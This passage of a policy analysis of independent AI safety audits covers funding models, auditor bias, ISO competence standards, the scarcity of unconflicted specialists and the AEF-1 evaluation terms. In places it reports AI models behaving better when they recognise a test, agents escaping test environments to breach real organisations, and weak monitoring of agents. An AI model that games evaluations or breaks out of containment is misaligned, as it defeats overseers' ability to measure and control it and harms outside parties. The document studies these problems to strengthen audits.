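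The researchers also raised the money for the central pool themselves. The trial therefore shows what can happen when the plant neither chooses nor pays the auditor, but it did not test a pool that the plants had to fund. The researchers acknowledge that collusion between the colleges and the auditors could weaken the results over a longer period, and two years may have been too short for it to start.

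### Who pays, who returns and who has training

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied a market in which the audited company usually had less say. They analysed 16,795 audits that one large firm carried out between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The audits checked whether the factories followed their buyers' rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire exits.

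The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Auditors recorded 8% fewer, or about 5.9, when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer paid. Buyers nearly always decided who would pay, and the researchers' interviews suggested that a factory's record did not influence this decision. It is therefore unlikely that auditors recorded fewer violations simply because the factories that paid had better conditions.

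Auditors also recorded 4% fewer violations when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. But a team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the firm's courses recorded about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two, a bigger difference than the one associated with who paid for the audit. Teams with more experienced members also recorded more violations, though each extra year of experience added less. All-male teams recorded fewer violations than mixed or all-female ones.

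These results are weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial. Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself over time and allowed for later audits tending to find fewer violations, but nobody went back to count the violations the auditors had missed. The effects are also modest. On these figures, people who distrust an AI audit have at least as much reason to ask who trained the auditors as to ask who paid for it.

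### Bias that auditors don't notice

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that most biased auditors do not realize what they are doing, unlike an auditor who invents a pollution reading. They call this process "moral seduction". The pressures on a professional build up gradually, each decision seems justified when she makes it, and she comes to believe that critics outside the profession are exaggerating. Moore and colleagues conclude that people should put little trust in an auditor's own assurance that she is independent.

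*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that ties to one side of a dispute swayed people's judgement even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The participants' private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests they believed what they said.

If bias usually works this way, punishment will not deter much of it. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, testimony to the US securities regulator, criticises reforms that rely on moral appeals and sanctions for assuming that auditors are deliberately corrupt. Disclosure may not help much either. Management And Accounting Web's summary of an article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore reports their view that investors can't correct accurately for a disclosed conflict of interest, and that disclosure could make the auditor more biased. That would weaken METR's reply to its critics,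 which relies partly on how much METR discloses.

According to the same summary, very little ambiguity is enough to bias judgements, and AI evaluators face a great deal of it. An evaluator might have to decide from a transcript whether a model's correct but incomplete advice gave a would-be attacker "significant" help. If she has spent months working beside the developer's biologists, who think it didn't, she may come to agree with them without noticing their influence.

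This argument has limits. Some auditors cheat knowingly, and Moore and colleagues themselves cite Waste Management, which overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion and whose auditor, according to US regulators, conspired to hide the true figures. The Gujarat results suggest that checks and better incentives can reduce cheating. The people with the most ties to a company are also often the ones who understand it best, an argument that Moore and colleagues acknowledge and that applies with some force to AI. Nelson, a critic, argued that people should trust the accounting profession and collect more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was the greater risk.

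The Gujarat trial and the psychological research are therefore mostly about different problems. An established AI evaluator is more likely to favour a client without realising it than to make up a test result. A bonus for accuracy may reduce that kind of bias less than it reduced invented readings. Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer should still help, because the evaluator would no longer have a client to please, though she could still grow fond of the biologists.

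### Rotating auditors

Replacing the auditor after a fixed period limits how close auditor and client can become. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States required the lead partner on a company's audit to change every five years, but Moore and colleagues point out that the accounting firm itself can stay. Duflo and colleagues report that three former heads of the US securities regulator had testified unsuccessfully in favour of mandatory auditor rotation.

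Rotating auditors does little if the company also chooses the next one. Gujarat limited auditors to three years at a plant, but they still falsely reported compliance. A firm that had to leave one plant needed another to hire it, so a reputation for leniency was still useful. The 4% difference in the factory study suggests that new auditors help somewhat, but that rotation alone is not enough.

Rotating auditors also has drawbacks. Several managers of factory audit firms told Short and colleagues that sending the same people back makes an audit quicker and cheaper. Duflo and colleagues accept that assignments of more than a year may be better where an auditor has to do a lot of work to learn about a client. Frontier developers are clients of that kind. If an evaluator needs two months to understand a developer's logs, tools and release procedures, learning takes up a sixth of the audit time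 when evaluators change every year, and an eighteenth when they change every three years. Rotation may also replace the best evaluator with a worse one, since very few people can test whether a model can help with pathogens.

A fixed term of about three years, which the developer can neither shorten nor renew, would be a reasonable compromise. The evaluator would have time to learn and no reason to please the developer in the hope of renewal. It might still hope for work from other developers, so someone other than those developers should choose their evaluators too.

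### Five ways to pay for an AI audit

Different payers expose an auditor to pressure from different people.

| Who pays | Who would normally choose the auditor | Who can still press the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer, by going elsewhere next time |
| A pool that developers must pay into | The pool's managers | Developers acting together, through the pool's rules or budget |
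| The government | A public agency | Politicians, and developers who lobby them |
| An insurer | The insurer | The insurer, if it fears losing the developer as a customer |
| Donors | The evaluator chooses its own projects | Donors, by not renewing a grant |

Under all five, a developer that controls access to its models and staff can also press the auditor by threatening to withhold it.

**The developer pays.** This arrangement is common because it can start at once and needs no new institution. Anthropic's payment of Accenture is an example. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, attributes it to the lack of any pooled or government fund so far. A developer that pays could still let someone else choose the auditor.

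*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that a shared fund, rather than the AI companies, choose and pay the assessors. Leading companies would each contribute, for example, 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which the paper estimates at between $10 million and $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, set minimum qualifications for assessors and keep a list of approved methods. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

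The money should be enough to start. If a fairly deep audit costs $1 million or a little more, even the smallest contribution would pay for several. Persuading developers to give up the choice of auditor would be harder. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring the founding members together and provide the first money. No single developer could then punish an assessor by taking its business away, but developers as a group might push to get gentle methods onto the approved list. If contributions are voluntary, a developer that dislikes its report can also stop paying. A compulsory levy would prevent this, though developers could still lobby over its size.

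**The government pays.** A public agency doesn't need repeat business from the developer, but companies can still influence it through the politicians who control its budget. In 2000 the US securities regulator drafted strict limits on the consulting that accounting firms could do for the companies they audited. According to Moore and colleagues, the large accounting firms lobbied against the plan and sharply increased their political donations. Members of Congress then pressed the regulator's chairman, and the final rule let the firms keep consulting as long as their clients disclosed the fees. AI developers could put similar pressure on an agency that pays for audits, and a government that wants its national companies to win a technological race may give in easily.

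**Insurers pay.** The party that would lose money from an accident pays to find out how likely one is. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to an 1865 boiler explosion at a brewery, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Credit ratings provide indirect evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

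But an insurer cares only about the losses it would have to cover. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, a disaster that does $50 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $500 million, so the insurer has little reason to pay for an audit that distinguishes between them. Koivula and Tlaie accept that the global scale of AI risks makes insurance difficult, and they want liability laws that make clear who must pay for harm. Some insurers may prefer not to cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude it from their policies. Insurers that do offer cover have to compete for developers' business, and might choose a lenient auditor to keep a customer.

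**Donors pay.** Donations have kept several evaluators independent of developers' money, but Koivula and Tlaie call this support unpredictable and too small for the auditing needed. Donors also have opinions, and an evaluator may sense that a foundation hopes for an alarming report as easily as it would sense what a developer wants. Multi-year grants from donors who disagree with one another would reduce the problem.

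A pool with a compulsory levy and independent managers looks like the best of the five for routine audits, because it comes closest to the Gujarat reform and doesn't depend on voluntary contributions. This is a judgement by analogy, since nobody has tried such a pool for AI.

### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat reform worked in a setting that differs from AI in at least three ways. One is that it had plenty of auditors, with 42 firms working in the first year. Brundage and colleagues count only a small number of specialised private AI evaluators, often focused on particular risks. If an audit needs a biology evaluator and the pool excludes those with close ties to the developer, a random draw might have only one candidate. The pool's managers would then have to choose and give their reasons.

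The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator could cut off their electricity. Better AI audits would change developers' behaviour less if a bad result had no consequences.

The largest difference is in what a second auditor can check. Gujarat had a standard way to measure each pollutant and a numerical limit for it, so a college could measure the same chimney's emissions ten days later and show that the auditor's figure was wrong. Some parts of an AI audit are similar. For example, anyone with access to the records can recheck whether the developer tested the biology filter before release.

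Repeating the test itself is harder. If the first evaluator finds that the filter blocks 98% of harmful questions and a second finds 91%, the first may have been lenient, but the developer may also have changed the model between the tests, or the second evaluator may be better at attacking filters. Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes update models during an evaluation, and that small differences in method can produce substantially different results. A pool that cut the first evaluator's pay because of the gap might be punishing it for the developer's update. A fair comparison would require the developer to preserve the exact version tested and both evaluators to record their methods in detail.

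The most important judgements lack shared criteria, so no one can check them by repeating an agreed measurement. The pool could instead give a second evaluator the same evidence without the first one's conclusion and publish any disagreement. This would reveal judgements that depend heavily on who makes them, but not a bias that both evaluators share, perhaps because they trained in the same place or rely on the same donors.

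Another kind of check does not need an agreed scale. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which a monitor's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. The pool could have a few of the developer's engineers weaken a test copy of the filter in a known way, so that it misses questions split into harmless-looking parts, and then see whether the evaluator notices. An evaluator that missed the flaw would have to explain why, and finding it but leaving it out of the report would be much harder to explain. The results would give the pool some basis for deciding whom to send next time, though finding planted flaws doesn't prove that an evaluator would find natural ones.

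## Checking that auditors are competent

An evaluator that misses a planted flaw in a biology filter may be going easy on the developer or may not know how to attack a filter. Better ways of choosing and paying evaluators won't give them skills they lack. Someone has to check those skills separately, and clause 7 of ISO 19011 covers how to do this.

### ISO's steps for evaluating an auditor

ISO's January 2025 draft sets out four steps for evaluating auditors. The people managing the audits determine what competence they need, set criteria for it, choose an evaluation method and carry out the evaluation. Auditors then have to keep their competence up to date. The published edition keeps the draft's headings for this clause almost unchanged.

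Suppose a developer's board wants an outside firm to find out whether the safety team followed its testing procedure for the biology filter, and whether the test was good enough. ISO would have the managers of the audit decide what skills the auditors need by first considering the audit's objectives, the developer's size and complexity, its products and the risks involved. If they skip this step, they will probably choose auditors based on who is available. Checking the procedure takes someone who can read logs and interview staff. Judging the test takes one person who can think like an attacker, another who knows laboratory work with pathogens, and a third who can assess how strong the evidence is from a score of 490 out of 500.

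ISO calls for criteria for auditor competence to be both quantitative, such as years of experience or hours of training, and qualitative, such as skill demonstrated at work. Years and hours are easy to verify but are weak evidence of competence in AI safety, since someone can audit factories for a decade without trying to bypass an AI system's safety filter. A more useful criterion would be that the candidate has recently bypassed a safeguard that its builders thought was sound.

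ISO lists six evaluation methods and recommends using at least two, because some may be more reliable than others. The last column of the table applies each method to an evaluator for the biology filter.

| Method | What ISO uses it for | How it could work here |
|---|---|---|
| Review of records | Verifying the auditor's background | Check her degrees, past jobs and published evaluations |
| Feedback | Learning how others see her performance | Ask former clients, and anyone who has repeated her tests |
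| Interview | Judging behaviour and testing knowledge | Ask her to criticise the 500-question test |
| Observation | Seeing whether she can apply what she knows | Watch her attack a practice filter |
| Testing | Examining knowledge, skills and their use | Give her a filter with a planted flaw |
| Post-audit review | Judging her work on a finished audit | Compare her findings with the flaws that attackers found later |

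A firm could meet ISO's minimum of two assessment methods by reviewing a candidate's CV and interviewing her, without anyone seeing her do the work. For AI safety auditors, at least one of the two methods should be observation or testing. Feedback from developers should be read carefully, because a developer may praise an evaluator for being lenient rather than skilled.

If an auditor doesn't meet the criteria, ISO recommends more training or experience, followed by a second evaluation. That works when the auditor needs to learn how to sample records, but there isn't enough time before a launch to train an auditor as a biologist.

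To stay competent, auditors should audit regularly and keep learning, including about changes in technology, but ISO sets no interval for this. An evaluator who last attacked a model two years ago may still be trying tricks that current models resist, and may have no experience with agents that can work on a task for hours. Repeating the practical test every year would be reasonable, even for well-known evaluators.

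ISO also lists 13 desirable kinds of behaviour, including tenacity and fortitude. It describes fortitude as acting responsibly even when that is unpopular or leads to confrontation. Exams don't measure fortitude very well, so references from people who have disagreed with the auditor may be the best evidence of it.

### What a team can share

ISO doesn't expect every auditor on a team to have the same competence, as long as the team as a whole has enough. If the auditors lack some of the competence they need, the managers should add a technical expert to advise them.

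In the filter audit, a biologist might report that the model's answers to twenty harmless-looking questions together provide usable instructions. That is an expert opinion. An auditor must make the audit finding on whether the developer broke its promise to block such instructions, so she must understand the opinion well enough to question it. She might ask how much a novice would still have to work out alone, and whether the biologist would have said the same about a good textbook. ISO includes the ability to "understand and consider technical experts' opinions" among an auditor's general skills. A team of accountants with one biologist could have every kind of knowledge it needs and still fail, because no accountant could tell when the biologist was wrong.

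The team leader needs further skills, such as assigning tasks to suit each member's competence and settling conflicts within the team. ISO expects leaders to have gained extra experience under another leader. In audits that cover several disciplines, leaders should recognise the limits of their own competence in each.

The 2018 edition of ISO 19011 dropped an annex listing what auditors need to know about particular disciplines, because there were too many management system standards to cover them all. The remaining guidance is general, such as knowing the fundamentals of the discipline and being able to apply its methods. That is sensible for a guide used by both factories and hospitals, but anyone auditing a developer's biology tests has to write their own list of the skills needed.

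### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for AI

ISO/IEC 42006 lists competence criteria for auditors who certify AI management systems. BSI (2025), the British standards body, explains that the standard gives specific criteria for each role because this certification market is new. India's accreditation board, NABCB, sets out the rules clause by clause in a checklist for certifiers, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

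Every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems, auditing principles, and ways to monitor and measure an AI management system. Every auditor must also know ISO/IEC 42001, the life cycle of an AI system and the client's type of business. Members of the audit team can divide the technical knowledge of the audited activity among themselves, but together they must understand algorithms and machine learning, software development, risk and impact assessment, data quality and bias, and, where relevant, information security.

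The certifier must also define the competence needed for each "technical area". An area can be a field of AI, such as image recognition, a use, such as fraud detection, or a combination. This approach suits a bank's fraud detector better than a frontier model, which has many uses. A certifier could reasonably label a frontier model's area "natural language processing" and send a team of language experts who know nothing about pathogens.

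ISO/IEC also set minimum experience for each auditor:

- education or professional training at university level;
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems;
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
- at least ten days of auditing, or three management system audits, within the past five years;
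- continuing professional development.

A candidate might have worked in IT for five years, including one year maintaining a customer-service chatbot, then taken a three-day course and spent ten days on quality audits under supervision. She could meet the minimum experience requirements. She may be quite good at finding out whether a developer made anyone responsible for testing each model, but she may never have tried to make a model do something it refused to do. The certifier would still have to check her against its own criteria for the technical area, so meeting the minimums should not be enough for it to send her to a frontier developer.

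A team leader must have taken part in all stages of at least three management system audits, and must have experience in audits supervised by someone who has carried out at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people could have met the second condition when the standard that sets it appeared in July 2025, so for up to two years after the year of publication, three information-security audits can replace the three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Without this exception, there might have been almost nobody to lead the early audits. It also means that a team leader in 2026 may have learned the job by auditing information-security controls such as password policies and backups.

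Other requirements in NABCB's checklist come closer to testing ability. Before an auditor starts work, a competent evaluator must watch her conduct an audit, and the certifier must keep checking her performance on site. People who review audit reports or handle appeals need much the same knowledge and experience as the auditors. The person who makes the final decision can know less, as long as a different employee has reviewed the report.

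A certifier may not outsource any of this work to another organisation. It may contract individual outside auditors and technical experts, who must tell it about any present or past relationship with the company they will audit. A certifier that needs help with the biology filter could therefore hire a biosecurity specialist, but it could not hand part of the audit to a biosecurity laboratory.

### Giving competent auditors enough time

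Even good auditors, if rushed, can miss problems that average auditors would find with more time. ISO/IEC therefore limit how far certifiers can cut audit time. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006, which is binding, governs how certifiers calculate the time, and Annex B gives worked examples.

Under the general standard for certifiers, audit time should depend on factors including the client's complexity, its number of sites, the results of past audits and the risks of its products. The certifier must record the time and the reasons for it. Under 42006, the total must include time for writing the report and for discussion within the team, and the certifier must add time when it needs to evaluate the client's response to a nonconformity.

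The certifier can divide the required audit time among its auditors but can't reduce the total. If the calculation gives 12 auditor-days, the certifier can send three people for four days or four people for three days, but not four people for two days, even if they work unusually fast.

The rules are less clear about technical experts. The general standard excludes their time from the audit's duration, but the times in Annex A of 42006 relate to the activities of the audit team and any technical experts on site. A certifier that needs a biologist for two days should add those days to the total. Otherwise, the auditors would have less time for their own work.

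All these hours are for auditing a management system. Evaluators that test models negotiate their time with the developer separately.

### Six skills for an AI safety audit

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. A team judging a developer's dangerous-capability tests needs at least six skills to meet that standard.

One skill auditors need is elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. A weak answer may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the model refused, misunderstood the question or needed a tool that the tester didn't provide. The number of attempts also matters. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds on 5% of single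 attempts therefore has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and an over 99% chance in a hundred. An attacker benefits from those hundred attempts only if he can recognise a correct answer among them.

The audit team also needs someone who understands test design and statistics. The biology filter blocked 490 of 500 harmful questions. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate, about 96.4% to 98.9%, would be valid only if the questions were a random sample of what attackers ask. The safety team wrote them from its own list, so the interval doesn't account for attacks missing from that list. If the safety team produced the questions by rewording ten originals, the test also provides much less information than 500 independently written questions would.

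Finding no failures can also mislead. If an attack fails 300 times out of 300, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, because an attack with that rate would fail all 300 times in about 5% of such tests. At that rate, 100,000 attempts would produce about 1,000 successes. These problems get worse as systems get more complicated. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that moving from a single model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation to the result.

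Another skill is recognising when a model behaves differently because it is being tested. An evaluator can give the model the same task in two settings, one that looks like an exam and one that looks like ordinary office work. If the model hides a mistake in 2 of 1,000 exam-like runs but in 15 of 1,000 office-like runs, the gap suggests that the exam understates the problem. If it hides a mistake in 2 of 1,000 runs in both settings, the evaluator still can't conclude that it behaves the same way when it isn't being tested, because it may have recognised both settings as tests.

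Researchers differ on how much evaluators can still learn in these conditions. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the settings tested, but he sees fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks for some very long-term goal. The two views are compatible, since Mallen was talking about today's models and Selsam about a trend. An evaluator has to know which conclusions her test can still support, and a general auditor would struggle to check her reasoning.

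A team that runs its own tests must be able to keep the model inside the test environment. It also needs a subject specialist, usually in biology or cybersecurity, to judge whether correct but incomplete advice would help a real attacker.

The last skill is ordinary organisational auditing, such as interviewing staff, tracing who approved a release and noticing missing documents. Technical specialists sometimes undervalue it. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which someone judges the whole risk after examining only one part of a company's work. For example, a specialist might spend a month examining a released model without asking whether the company uses a more dangerous one internally.

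The table compares these skills with the two sets of ISO rules and suggests a practical check for each.

| Skill | How far the ISO rules cover it | A practical check |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out full capability | Barely; the team must know AI tools and methods | Give the candidate a model with a known ability that simple questions don't reveal |
| Test design and statistics | Partly, through sampling and data science | Ask her to find the faults in a flawed test |
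| Recognising different behaviour under test | Not at all by name | Give her a model trained to behave better in exams |
| Containing a test | Only indirectly, through information security | Have her inspect an environment with one route out left open |
| Biology or cybersecurity | Information security where applicable; biology only if the certifier includes it | Have another specialist review her past judgements without knowing whose they are |
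| Organisational auditing | Fully | Watch her conduct an audit |

Auditors who meet the requirements of ISO/IEC 42006 may not be able to judge whether a test was any good. This isn't the standard's fault, because a certifier examines how the developer manages its risks and doesn't rerun the tests, so its auditors don't need to know how to attack a model.

Auditors' credentials, including the Certified Internal Auditor qualification, have similar limits. ISO/IEC 42006 requires "recognized AIMS-specific qualifications", meaning qualifications in AI management systems. These are useful for organisational auditing but don't show that someone can break a safeguard. Security testers can earn certificates by breaking into practice computers. Those certificates are good evidence of skill in cybersecurity, but weak evidence that the holder can get the best performance out of a language model.

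Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with endorsements for specialities and several tiers of certificate. A client would learn much more from an endorsement in biology or containment than from a general certificate in AI auditing, especially if candidates had to earn the endorsement by doing the work. Examiners would be hard to find, because at first they would have to come from the same small group as the candidates. The exam would also need new problems almost as often as developers release new models.

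### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, a lack of skill in containment caused more visible harm than a lack of any of the other five skills. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Some of the tests in which models reached real organisations involved Irregular, an outside AI security firm.

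In Anthropic's case, the misconfiguration points to a human failure in setting up the tests, whatever the models then did. A developer can evidently know a great deal about what its models can do and still fail to contain them, because building a model and isolating a computer network are different jobs. The tests also provided some evidence of capability, but to the detriment of organisations that had not agreed to take part.

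OpenAI's case raises questions about monitoring as well as containment, because if agents leave the test environment, somebody should notice quickly and be able to stop them. METR and Redwood Research later found flaws in how OpenAI monitors its agents, so OpenAI needed to get better at monitoring too.

Irregular's involvement shows that hiring a specialist firm does not remove the danger, though the firm did not necessarily make the mistake. One party may build the test environment and another may connect the model to it, each assuming that the other has checked for a route to the internet. Afterwards, each has a reason to blame the other. Determining whose competence failed would require records of who configured the environment, who approved it and who was monitoring the test.

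Both companies have since brought in more outside evaluators. This adds expertise, but it also means more organisations will be setting up dangerous tests, often in a rush and on systems they don't know well.

Before a test starts, someone who didn't build the environment should try to escape it with a harmless program and check that none of the names, addresses and passwords in the test belong to anyone real. Someone with the authority to stop the test should watch it while it runs. The contract should assign each of these tasks to the developer or the evaluator. An auditor who only reviews the developer's tests can ask for records of the same checks and, if there are none, report that as a finding regardless of the test results.

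### How few specialists have no ties

Most people with these skills learned them at or near a frontier developer, because the companies have the newest models and the records of failed tests, and employ many of the people who can explain them. Companies also pay staff partly in shares and hire evaluators on contract, so someone who became competent this way may also have a financial tie to a developer.

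Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom, which promotes independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government. He said that evaluators need expertise, so they will probably have crossed paths with people at AI companies during their careers.

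Excluding specialists with ties to a developer can quickly narrow the choice of auditors. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 specialists could help to audit the developer with the biology filter, and each is strong in one of the six skills. Fourteen own shares in the developer and are excluded. Twelve worked there in the past two years, but eight of them also own shares, so this rule excludes only four more. Thirteen have done paid work for the developer in the past two years. Four of them are already excluded, so this rule excludes another nine and leaves 13 of the original 40.

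| Main skill | At the start | After removing shareholders | After removing recent employees | After removing paid contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out full capability | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Test design and statistics | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Recognising different behaviour under test | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Containing a test | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Biology | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Organisational auditing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
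| **Total** | **40** | **26** | **22** | **13** |

An audit team of thirteen can still lack necessary skills. On this team, eight are statisticians or organisational auditors, only one person can draw out a model's full capability, only one is a biologist, and nobody can tell whether the model behaves differently under test. If the biologist is busy during the audit, the team can't judge the filter at all. The client has also not yet asked about the auditors' spouses and housemates, or whether the auditors get free use of the developer's models.

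The numbers are made up, but the pattern is plausible. Independence rules exclude the most people with the skills that are hardest to learn outside a developer, and few with the skills that any large accounting firm can supply. A strict rule could therefore produce an audit team that appears fully independent but can't answer the main question.

Waiting helps a little, but a former employee who might be free to take part after two years would by then know about models that the developer no longer sells. Specialists from a rival developer have no tie to the company under audit, but they have an interest in seeing it embarrassed. New specialists could learn by working under experienced ones, as ISO recommends for auditors generally. This is probably the best long-term answer, but it takes years, and the trainees will need access to unreleased models before anyone has reason to trust them.

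Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia and subcontracting where one organisation lacks the necessary expertise. That helps when another organisation has the missing skill and no conflict of interest. In the example, no firm in the pool is both able to check whether a system behaves differently when tested and free of conflicts, so combining firms would not solve the problem.

### Using conflicted specialists in narrow roles

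The remaining option, suggested by Brundage and colleagues, is to have recent former employees answer narrow questions under an independent lead auditor. Suppose the team brings back one of the five specialists who can recognise when a model behaves differently under test. She left the developer eight months ago and has sold her shares. The lead auditor chooses 200 runs, asks her whether the model treated them as tests, keeps the complete transcripts and writes the finding. The report names her former employer beside her answer.

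This resembles ISO's technical expert role. Certifiers would have more trouble adopting it, because they may not use anyone, whether on staff or external, who discloses a possible conflict of interest unless they can demonstrate that no conflict exists.

NABCB's checklist applies this rule to every certifier. The specialist in the example could hardly meet it, so Brundage and colleagues' remedy is less strict than established certification practice. The shortage is a fair reason to be less strict, as long as the report discloses this.

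The weakness of relying on a specialist is that her answer to one narrow question can decide the whole audit. The developer's good results stand if she says the model didn't recognise the tests, but may be worthless if she says it did. The lead auditor is accountable for the finding because he signs it, but he can't check it if he can't follow her reasoning. Any bias she has then passes into a conclusion signed by someone with no ties to the developer.

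The lead can reduce this risk without becoming a specialist himself. He can mix in some runs where he already knows the answer, such as runs from a model trained to behave better in tests, and check whether the specialist spots them. He can also give the same 200 runs to a second specialist with different ties, perhaps one who has worked for a rival, and keep the two from conferring. The report should include both answers if they disagree. Agreement makes the result more credible, though the two may still share a blind spot.

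When the lead still cannot tell whether the answer is sound, he should limit his conclusion to what the team could check. He should also state that nobody without ties to the developer has confirmed that the model behaves the same way outside the test.

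## Agreeing access, time and the right to publish

A team with every necessary skill and no ties to the developer may still be unable to judge the biology filter or to publish all it finds. The developer might give the team only two days with the model, hold back the logs of failed tests or cut the worst finding from the public report. Auditors have the most influence over access, time and publication before they accept the job, because they can still refuse it.

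### Checking that the audit is feasible

ISO's auditing guidance calls for determining whether an audit is feasible before the team prepares its plan. Under the 2018 edition, auditors consider whether they will have enough information, cooperation from the auditee, and time and resources. If the audit isn't feasible, they should propose an alternative to the audit client, with the auditee's agreement.

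Suppose the firm auditing the biology filter asks for 20 working days, the logs of every test (including abandoned ones) and private interviews with the three engineers who built the filter. The developer offers five days, the final logs and one interview. The firm can probably check whether the developer tested the filter before release, but it can't judge whether the filter would stop a capable attacker. The firm could propose a narrower audit that covers only the test dates, or ask the client to postpone the launch.

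Some obstacles appear only after an audit has started. Under ISO's principle of fair presentation, auditors should report these, along with any unresolved disagreement with the auditee. An auditor who expected three interviews and got one should report that, even if everything she saw was in order.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators and developers agree on access rights before a review begins, so that the developer can't restrict access once the evaluator finds something worrying. The agreement should also cover security, the evaluator's independence and legal protection. But no evaluator can list in advance everything she will need. If she finds a log entry about a test nobody told her about, she will want to see that test. The agreement should therefore say who decides on further requests and how quickly, and let her publish any refusals.

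Developers have good reasons to limit access. A stolen model or a leaked method for bypassing a filter could do serious harm, and every extra person with access makes a leak more likely. The same paper lists possible precautions, such as company-managed devices, escorted access and activity logs, but warns that too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records can make an assessment less independent, or at least less credible. If an evaluator works on the developer's laptop and the developer logs every file she opens, its managers could learn what she suspects before she has finished checking. One solution would be to let only the security staff see the activity logs, and only to investigate a suspected leak.

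### AEF-1, a standard set of conditions

AEF-1 is the closest thing AI evaluators have to standard terms. The AI Evaluator Forum published it in December 2025 under the full title *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It covers evaluators' access, their independence and the transparency of their work, and includes a checklist that shows readers the conditions under which an evaluator worked.

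AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. It also requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. These include any shares the evaluator or its staff hold and any staff on the project who also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

The AI Evaluator Forum names three early adopters of the AEF-1 standard: Transluce, METR and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology. All three are evaluators, and staff from each helped write the standard. AEF-1 therefore shows what evaluators think they need, but it binds a developer only if the developer accepts the same terms in a contract.

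Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard is full of loopholes. The employment question covers only people who work for a developer at the time of the evaluation, so someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer "no". He points to METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, where METR answered "no" to this question even though one evaluator was talking to Anthropic about a job. Journals usually ask about a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the 48 months before submission.

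He also objects to how AEF-1 treats competitors. It bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but doesn't bar the developer's rivals from doing so, although the evaluator would have to disclose a rival's shareholding. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds the shares. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing drug company can join the discussion but can't vote on recommendations those ties affect.

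AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts could be read to cover a pending job offer, although no question on its checklist mentions one. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own report, which suggests that evaluators can disclose more than the checklist asks for. But people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it, so adding questions about the past few years and about job offers would be an easy improvement.

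He also argues that AEF-1 can't stop developers from using future access as leverage. This is harder to fix because an evaluator can disclose that it hopes to see the next model, but no checklist can guarantee it access.

Outsiders can't easily complete the AEF-1 checklist. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied it to evaluation projects using public documents. The contract terms were secret, so the researchers had to infer access and independence from those documents. AEF-1 is much more useful when the evaluator completes it, because the evaluator has read the contract.

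### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

SecureBio's disclosure about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, shows how far practice can fall short of AEF-1. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model before public release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got four business days, or six calendar days. That is a fifth of the time the standard describes as often necessary.

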